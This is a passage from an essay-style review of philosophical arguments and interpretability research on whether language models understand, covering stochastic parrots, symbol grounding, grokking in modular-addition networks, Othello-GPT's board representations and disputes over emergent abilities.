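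The octopus example combines a principle with a prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The prediction has not held up well for chatbots, which now give sensible advice about bears. But their training text includes a great deal about bears, sticks and emergencies, while the octopus only overheard two islanders chatting. The octopus might therefore fail, and its failure might tell us little about language models.

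In Bender and Koller's view, the octopus wouldn't understand the messages even if it never made a mistake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they take meaning to be a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. The octopus has only the expressions. Harnad described a similar position in 1990, when he named the symbol-grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, but every definition leads only to more symbols and never to the things they stand for, such as a horse or a bowl of rice.

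Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) takes no firm view on what the octopus represents, but objects that the principle ignores what a clever enough octopus could work out. Scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see by asking what would produce the patterns they observe. The octopus could ask in the same way what sort of world would produce these messages. When one islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus might reason about tension and flying objects, both of which exist under water in some form.

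That last step helps the octopus more than it helps a text-only model. The octopus has a body and knows about pushing and grabbing, so it can base its hypotheses on that experience. A model trained only on text would have to form all its hypotheses from the structure of the text. That structure may be rich enough, since people wrote the text while dealing with the world. But the claim that it is rich enough needs evidence as much as the claim that it isn't, and either claim is hard to defend "a priori".

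### Stochastic parrots

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the sceptics their most popular phrase, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). The paper described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data. According to a passage that Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues quote, the resulting text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Readers find it meaningful because they are used to language that does have these things behind it.

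Calling a language model a "stochastic parrot" is different from saying that it repeats what it has memorised or that it predicts words, though people often take the phrase to mean one or the other. Parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything, and Grzankowski, Downes and Forber note that a system that predicts words could, at least in principle, also be sensitive to what they mean.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a purer case of meaning that exists only for the observer. An ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't mean to draw him, so the line isn't a picture of him by itself, although we can see it as one. But the resemblance is a coincidence, and we wouldn't expect the ant to draw Roosevelt next. A chatbot can keep writing relevant sentences about Churchill because people who knew about him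 wrote its training text, so its success isn't a coincidence like the ant's.

Bender and her colleagues argue that a model can't have communicative intent or a model of the reader because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues answer that this claim is hard to establish. Predicting what people write may be easier for a system that represents what they believe and want. Developers also train chatbots on human preferences, which is another reason chatbots might represent their readers.

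This reply is a stronger argument for models of the reader than for intentions. A system might represent a reader's beliefs very well without trying to tell her anything. Training on people's preferences also rewards answers that please them, and wanting to please people is different from wanting to inform them. But understanding someone else's sentence may not require intentions of one's own. A person who reads a letter addressed to a stranger can understand it without communicating with anyone.

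Goldstein and Levinstein also think the parrot argument would rule out understanding in people, who learn a great deal by picking up statistical patterns. Their better point is that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. If keeping track of how springs behave helps a model predict physics textbooks, training will favour whatever in the model does this. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which the AI researcher Murray Shanahan co-wrote, says that current models are surely more than stochastic parrots, even though people often cite Shanahan for the opposite view.

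### Knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. He compares a man, Bob, with a simple chatbot when both are asked what country lies south of Rwanda and both answer "Burundi". Bob knows that a person asked, has some idea of what she wants to know, and could look at a map if she doubted him. The bare model inside the chatbot has only calculated that "Burundi" is a likely continuation.

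Shanahan thinks it is a serious mistake to confuse knowing which words tend to follow others with knowing a fact. For example, "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. The example shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ. It doesn't show that a system which predicts words knows only which words follow, because a good way to predict the answers to thousands of questions about African borders might be to have something like a map.

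He considers the reply that training may have produced internal mechanisms that deserve names like "knowledge" and "belief". He accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, and perhaps everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. But he argues that, whatever else has emerged, the bare model can't check its words against anything outside itself, so its mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to whether those words are true.

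This seems to conflate being able to check a belief with having a belief that is sensitive to the truth. A historian locked in a room without books can't check her beliefs either, but they may still be sensitive to the truth because of how she acquired them. Shanahan could reply that she was once able to check, and that the idea of a true belief comes from creatures who can go and look. In that case, the important question is whether a system can find out that it was wrong.

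In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says his earlier paper was about when it is appropriate to use certain words, such as "belief". He rejects the reading that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. We use "belief" most naturally of creatures that change what they do and say when they discover something. If you ask a simple chatbot whether the pot over there is full of water, it can't walk over and look. We need fewer caveats to use the word for a system that can take in images, fewer still for one that can also fetch web pages or run programs, and fewest for a robot that can go to the pot.

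Many current chatbots look things up and run programs, and some revise their answers when the results are unexpected. Shanahan's account therefore implies that we should be more willing to speak of their beliefs than we were in 2022. They still predict tokens, but they can now do more with the predictions, so the difference he names is a matter of degree and of how engineers build the whole system.

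### Reference without a body

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that a model's internal states could be about the world even if the model can't go and look at anything. Their reason is that most of what anyone knows, such as what we know about the ancient Babylonians, doesn't come from direct contact either. We build new knowledge on old knowledge, much of it from books, and people who write books put a great deal about the world into them.

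The usual worry is that your thoughts about cats are about cats partly because cats caused them, whereas only text caused a model's states. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats caused the text, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model. They add that the chain needn't run directly from the thing represented. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, even though the storm doesn't make the barometer fall and a drop in air pressure causes both.

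A causal chain isn't enough, however, because a footprint is caused by a foot but has no thoughts about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* sets out two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and a process such as evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

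They argue that chatbots can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people wrote it in response to the world. During further training, developers reward accurate answers. The accuracy of an answer about uranium depends on uranium, so this training favours internal states that carry information about uranium. They are more tentative about pretraining alone, which they think might be enough in a limited domain such as a board game, where keeping track of the board helps to predict the next move.

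On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If engineers attach a language model to a robot only to translate instructions into commands, the arm's movement doesn't give the model's words any new connection to the world. For the robot to add one, training has to link seeing, acting and succeeding, as it does in some recent models for robots. Adding images isn't sufficient either, since a model that receives pixels might learn only patterns of pixels.

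Søgaard objects that history can't make this much difference. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good that the further training changes none of its weights. The models before and after the further training would be identical, but only the second would refer to anything. Someone who thinks history determines meaning has to accept this odd result, though they may not mind, since they already accept that a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery if the wrong people printed it. But the result does suggest that this kind of reference can't explain what a model can do, because the two models would behave identically.

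Names raise a further problem. According to Saul Kripke, a chain of speakers can carry a name like "Napoleon" back to its bearer only if each new speaker intends to use it as the previous one did. Models may have no intentions, but Millière and Buckner describe several ways around this. Jessica Pepp, for example, argues that a name can keep its reference through mechanical repetition. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question whether reference matters so much. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machines exist, and we grasp it by knowing how it connects with ideas like energy and friction. A text-only model has plenty of evidence about such connections.

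Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's states could be about the world without the model understanding anything. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on their summary, pointed out that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. He thinks that no causal description could capture understanding. His example doesn't support a claim that broad, because the claim would apply to neurons too. But the example does show that being about something is a modest achievement. A system that understood temperature could also work out that a pond will freeze or explain why it did, which a thermometer can't do.

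### Blockhead

Like the argument from parts, the parity objection can rebut an argument against understanding but can't show that a system understands. It applies equally to a spreadsheet, which also consists of simple operations. Gomes and Shyam acknowledge that their criticism of the slogans implies nothing positive about what current AI can do.

Some facts about a machine's workings remain relevant despite this objection. Millière and Buckner recall a thought experiment that Block published in 1981 about a machine now known as Blockhead. It holds an intelligent conversation by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges for whatever the user has typed and returning the stored reply. You could talk to it for an hour without noticing anything wrong, but most people who were then shown the database would conclude that the machine hadn't understood any of the conversation.

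Replying that a brain is only cells would not defend Blockhead, because "it looks up every reply in a table" describes how the machine is organised, not what it is made of. Each answer sits in its own entry, independent of the others. If someone changed the entry in which Blockhead says that Paris is in France, it would still recommend French restaurants to visitors to Paris. Like the LOOK-UP program that stores measurements of falling objects, it contains many instances of a connection but not the connection itself. Unlike LOOK-UP, Blockhead is stipulated to have no gaps, so no test of its answers could reveal that it uses a table. Anyone who judges understanding by behaviour alone therefore has to say that Blockhead understands.

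A language model can't literally be a Blockhead, a machine that stores every sensible conversation in advance. Even with only ten sensible next words at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-word conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that models memorise some passages word for word but have a limited capacity to do so, and produce text that isn't in their training data.

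A model that is more than a lookup table may still fall short of understanding. A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, meaning they handle new cases similar enough to their training examples and fail on cases that are too different. Interpolation can be quite sophisticated, and people do it too. But a model that could only interpolate would have a poorer grasp of how things are connected than its fluent answers suggest.

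### Which low-level facts would count?

A low-level fact about a system counts against understanding only if it would differ between a system that understands and one that doesn't. "It multiplies matrices" doesn't count, because it is equally true of a trained model and of the same network filled with random numbers. "It predicts the next token" doesn't count either, because it is true of both the best chatbot and a crude program that picks whichever word most often follows the previous one. "It looks up every reply in a table" does count, because it rules out the shared connections that grasping a subject requires.

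Different facts matter for different kinds of understanding. To judge whether a model's states are about the world, we need to know what its developers trained it on and what they rewarded. The lack of feedback within its layers, or of a metabolism, might count against the model consciously comprehending anything, but only if consciousness depends on such things.

If we treat understanding as an ability, we need to know what information the model reuses across questions. Suppose it can tell you which country Lyon is in, what language people speak there and what currency they use. Researchers then alter one internal state so that the model places Lyon in Japan. If it also says that people in Lyon speak Japanese and pay in yen, the three answers depend on a shared piece of information. If only the answer about the country changes, the model looks more like a table of stored answers, at least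 for Lyon.

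## Two small networks whose workings have been read: modular addition and Othello

Altering an internal state and watching which answers change is easiest in a small network that does one well-defined job. Two standard examples are a network that adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock and a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In both cases, researchers proposed a higher-level description of what the units do together, then tested it by altering the network.

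### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to complete tables of modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a clock, for example, 7 + 8 gives 3. The researchers trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 8 comes after 7.

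In one run, the network was trained on half of a table for division modulo 97, where numbers start again at 0 after 96. Within 1,000 training steps it could reproduce almost all the entries it had seen, but it did no better than chance on the others. It had apparently memorised its half of the table. Its accuracy on the unseen entries barely improved in the first 100,000 steps. It then began to rise, and after nearly a million steps the network got almost all of them right.

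The researchers called this late success "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Grokking doesn't always happen. Even when trained on 95% of the entries in a table for the formula x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised what it had seen.

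The name implies that the network understands something. Its scores show that it handles new cases but not how, and some methods would involve more understanding than others.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network gets its answers. Their transformer has a single layer with 512 units, and it adds modulo 113. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through them it could also do nearly all the others.

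The method is easier to follow with 12 numbers than with 113. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. For 7 these are about −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and about −0.87. It combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry, where A and B are the angles of the two numbers:

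cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results are 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The extra turn doesn't change them, because 450 degrees and 90 degrees have the same cosine and sine.

Each possible answer then gets a score, cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of that answer. The right answer scores 1. But 2 and 4 are close behind with 0.87, so a little noise could produce a mistake. The network avoids this by doing the same calculation at several speeds, or frequencies. Suppose that each hour is worth 150 degrees instead of 30. The sum still matches 3, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 3 a clear lead:

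| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 6 or 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each column traces a wave around the clock face, and 3 is the only hour where both waves peak. With 113 numbers and one frequency, the best wrong answer would score more than 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so the real network needs more than one frequency to separate them clearly, and it uses five.

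A memorised table would give the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues needed evidence from inside the network. They found that the activity of 433 of the 512 units fits simple wave formulas well, each with a single frequency. When they replaced the activity of all 433 units with the formulas' values, the network's accuracy stayed the same.

The researchers also tried ablation, which means removing part of a network's activity to see what it contributes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the predictions clearly worse. Removing everything except the five made them slightly better, cutting an already tiny loss by 70%. Blocking the signals from the units that carry these five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from guessing blindly among 113 answers.

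This is a good example of coarse-graining, since five waves predict what more than 200,000 weights will do. The description also comes with the local mechanism that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

### The gradual change behind the jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track the network's use of them through training. At each stage they measured how well the network did with only these frequencies, and how well it did on its training sums without them. If the network relies on memory, removing the frequencies should barely affect its performance on those sums.

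For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers to the training sums. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric method gradually took over on those sums, but performance on new sums hardly changed because the remains of the memorised answers were still interfering. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply only when those remains faded, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

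The researchers attribute the change largely to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights a little. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of separate sums, so weight decay favours it once both methods work. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also explains the process by one circuit that memorises and another that generalises. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without weight decay or something similar. But the division network that took nearly a million steps had no weight decay, so weight decay may not explain every case. Nanda and colleagues also couldn't predict when a jump would come.

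### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method with angles the Clock and describes another that some networks use, the Pizza, which relies on the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both equal 3, and their halfway points lie on the same line through the centre. The halfway point of every other pair that adds up to 3 is also on that line, so the line identifies the answer. Small changes in a network's design can switch it abruptly from one method to the other, and many networks run several imperfect Pizzas at once.

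*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas are versions of one more abstract method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, you can sometimes identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3, 7 or 11. If it is also divisible by 3, it must be 3. In the networks, each group of units roughly narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one.

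So there may be no single correct level at which to describe these networks. The Clock and the Pizza differ in their geometry, but the more abstract description fits both. That description may hold quite widely. At least the trigonometry extends beyond transformers that read symbols, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

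### Does the network understand addition?

Training turned this network from something like the LOOK-UP program, which stores a table of measurements, into something like EQUATION, which uses a general formula. If understanding is a graded ability, it is hard to deny that the network gained some. It correctly answers thousands of sums that were not in its training data, using a method that reflects how the numbers are related. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* counts discovering such a compact circuit as the highest of its tiers of understanding.

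But the amount of understanding is very small, and a teacher would expect more from a child. The network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, can't explain an answer, and can't use addition to work out how many chairs a room needs.

Another question is what the network's states are about. Power and colleagues point out that adding modulo 96 is the same task to a network as multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 97, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. In a smaller example, multiplication modulo 5, 2 × 4 gives 3. If 1, 2, 4 and 3 are renamed 0, 1, 2 and 3, this becomes 1 + 2 = 3, which is addition modulo 4. A network that had learned the table perfectly might therefore have learned addition or multiplication, and nothing inside it would determine which. Searle made a similar point about the symbols in his room, and he seems to be right for a task this isolated.

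### A board that the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a person would keep track of the colour of every disc.

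Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, each an arbitrary symbol for one square. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. One version learned from about 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from a much smaller set of championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then trained a network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

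To find out whether the network represents the board, researchers used probes, which are small separate programs trained here to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only computes weighted sums and was wrong about at least 20% of squares. A slightly more complex probe was wrong about only 1.7% in the best layer. A powerful probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, but the same kind of probe was wrong about more than 25% of squares when applied to an untrained network. Training must therefore have made the board much easier to read from the network's activity.

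As with the recordings of single neurons, the network might not use the information that the probe extracts, but here researchers could test this directly. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity mid-calculation until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves legal on the altered board. Without the adjustment, the network made an average of 2.68 errors per position for the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. With the adjustment, the average was 0.12.

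They repeated the test with boards that no legal game could reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is perhaps the most impressive result, because the network can't have seen any examples of moves from such positions. One change to the "board" produced the right changes in its moves, much as moving Lyon to Japan should change the language and the currency.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network mainly classifies discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the same black disc counts as "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. When the researchers trained linear probes to make this distinction, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They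 could also change the network's moves just by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to its activity, which left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped discs and 0.02 when they erased them.

So the higher-level description existed, but it differed from the one people first thought of. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models, if they represent the world, may also divide it up in ways that don't match human concepts.

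### A bag of heuristics

A person who follows a game of Othello from a list of moves updates an imaginary board after each move, using the same rule everywhere on the board. Othello-GPT can't work like this, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. In 2024, researchers examined individual units to find out how it does work. One unit roughly follows the rule that if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and it doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers' best guess was that the network works out the board using many such rules of thumb, which correct each other's mistakes, rather than a general method.

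Krakauer and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT's internal model is as compressed as the first papers implied. They have a point, since a program that applied the actual rules would be far shorter and would never make an illegal move. But the criticism is mainly about how the network works out the board, and a messy process can still produce an accurate result. People often find their way around a town using a jumble of landmarks and may still know where the station is. However, if understanding Othello means grasping the rule that explains why discs change colour, a bag of heuristics falls short.

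Krakauer and colleagues also think there was only weak evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose legal moves. But the interventions look like fairly strong evidence that it does, because altering the representation changed the network's moves to fit the altered board.

Some caution is still warranted because Li and colleagues got their best results by adjusting five layers one after another, which may have forced the outcome. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) answers that adjusting a single layer also had some effect. It compares the network's activity to scratch paper on which successive layers write and read the board at the same time, so changing the board requires correcting it in several places.

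Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move on, the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could first read the whole board correctly. Late in the game most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal, so shortcuts may be enough to find legal moves. But changing the network's internal board still changed its moves at this stage, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The most likely explanation is that the network uses both the board and the shortcuts.

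### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can predict very well without an accurate model of the process that produces its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

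"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes a stricter test. A network with a coherent model should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves if they lead to the same situation, and different continuations if they don't. The paper applies this test to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and a probe could read its current location with 91% accuracy. But it scored 0.10 out of 1 on recognising that two routes had led to the same situation.

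The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the directions from a network trained on random routes. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. In another test, they sometimes replaced a network's turn with a different legal one, as a road closure might. When each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced, the share of valid journeys from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 8%. The network trained on random routes did much better, perhaps because its training included more unusual situations.

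This shows that an accurate probe doesn't prove that a network has a coherent model. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games does well on the test, but the version trained on championship games fails, even though it also usually makes legal moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks can apply what they have learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions fitted a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't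 depend on distance. The predictions of a comparison program given the true masses, positions and velocities fitted Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was still wrong. Mass does affect the motion of such pairs, so the error can't be due only to the fact that a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, which gave the first network little chance to learn about it. Like Kepler, the network could predict orbits, but it did not learn a law like Newton's that explains them and applies elsewhere.

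They tested Othello networks similarly, by teaching them new tasks that depended on the board. The trained transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike than one that had never seen a game. Another type of network, which they trained further to reconstruct the board, often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. It had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. The interventions still show that Othello-GPT uses a board to predict moves, but these results suggest that a network can have such a model and fail to use it when learning something else. That is a serious gap if understanding includes handling new kinds of question.

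### From a world model to understanding

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a representation of a world that ideally preserves that world's structure, and takes the Othello results as evidence that language models can have one. The AI researcher Andrew Ng went further and connected such models with a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the experiments show there is a representation of the board that helps to predict moves, and that calling it a world model adds nothing to this evidence. Othello-GPT understands Othello positions if "understanding" just means using such a representation, but a claim that it understands them in any stronger sense needs further argument.

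Othello-GPT can handle one kind of counterfactual, since its moves change correctly when a disc changes colour. It can't explain why a move is legal, and it doesn't represent winning as a goal. Its states plausibly carry information about positions in the game. They couldn't be about anything else, because nobody played the random games on a real board.

We can't infer directly from either network what happens in a large language model. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one layer doing one task, and larger models have many more circuits for much harder tasks. A large model may not even add in the same way. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a bag of heuristics behind language models' arithmetic. Othello is also unusually convenient because the moves determine the true board, which researchers need to know to train a probe or check an intervention. Nobody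 has a complete list of the facts a model should represent in a conversation about a divorce.

The failures of small networks don't automatically carry over to large models either. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, whereas the training text of a large language model includes physics textbooks that state Newton's law. But broader training data doesn't guarantee coherence. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several large models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. When two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, however, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible.

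## What language models can do as they grow, and where they fail

Nobody understands the workings of a large language model as fully as those of the two small networks, so most evidence about large models comes from testing what they do. Some of this evidence seems to support emergence directly. Larger models can do things that smaller models of the same design can't, as if adding more simple parts were enough to produce a new ability.

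### Abilities that appear suddenly

As developers add weights, training text and computing power, a language model's average loss on ordinary text falls predictably along a smooth curve, but its scores on particular tasks can be less predictable. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In their graphs, scores are no better than guessing up to a certain model size, then climb steeply.

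Three-digit addition is the standard example. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces these figures to a 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues.

In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing, and OpenAI suggested that its design or training task might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion weights, later did better than chance. GPT-3's failure was therefore poor evidence about what such models could do.

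### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a four-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors in different digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴.

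| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all four right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.81 |

A weaker model that got each digit right with probability 0.3 would give a fully correct answer less than 1% of the time. It might seem unable to add, although it would get each digit right three times as often as random guessing would.

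If we apply the same reasoning in reverse to the real scores of 1%, 8% and 80%, the models get about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right in a three-digit answer. Digit accuracy rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the two smaller models, and by about 13 per doubling between the two larger ones. Measured this way, the jump becomes a fairly steady improvement that slows slightly. These estimates are rough because errors in different digits aren't really independent. For example, forgetting to carry can make several digits wrong at once.

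Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size. They also asked many more questions, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. With enough questions, even the small models did better than chance.

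Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a similar way. If there are two options and the probability a model gives to the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its answer changes from wrong to right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, multiple choice or an exact match with the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also made an ability "emerge" in simple networks that reconstruct pictures, just by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

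Wei and colleagues had already noticed that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress. But they thought this could at best partly explain sudden jumps in ability, since it doesn't account for why performance on the intermediate steps of a problem should suddenly rise above chance.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The size of that error is a good reason not to rely on the model for calculations, but a weaker reason to deny that it has made progress, because getting the other three digits right takes some skill at adding.

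Stronger evidence for sudden jumps in ability comes from studies where the jumps remain when researchers change the score. One team followed three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, through training. On some exams the models did no better than guessing until their loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level, even with scores that give partial credit for confidence in the right answer. Another team trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which one badly chosen score would not easily explain.

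*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. Training begins with random weights, so two networks of the same size can turn out differently. The researchers trained hundreds of small networks and found that, near the size where an ability appears, some runs succeed and others fail, with few in between. As networks get bigger, the share of successes rises gradually. A researcher who trains only one network of each size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck.

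*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. Nobody knows yet which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in how the model works.

### Why jumps matter little to the argument from parts

When the mirage paper came out, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His results don't address this, because they compare large models with small ones, not a model with its own units. No single unit in the 175-billion-weight model can read a three-digit sum and write down the answer, but the model usually can. That would be true even if the skill had grown smoothly as models got larger.

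A jump in performance can also happen without any interesting emergence. Krakauer and colleagues mention a computer program that doesn't work at all until its programmer adds the last missing piece, and then works perfectly.

### Five signs of emergence

Krakauer and colleagues want to replace the search for jumps with a search for new organisation inside the model. They think we can usually speak of emergence when at least some of these conditions hold:

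1. **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation needs a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system forms a compressed representation of its data and makes use of it.
4. **Novel bases:** the system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks with which it can encode many regularities.
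5. **Generalisation:** abilities from one task help with different tasks.

Benchmark scores alone can't establish most of these. A rapid rise in addition scores might look like criticality, for example, but we would also need to find a change in the network that made a simpler description possible. Krakauer and colleagues think it is premature to assume such a change. A single number, the temperature, controls the change in a freezing liquid, while the "size" of a language model stands for billions of interdependent weights and an enormous amount of human writing.

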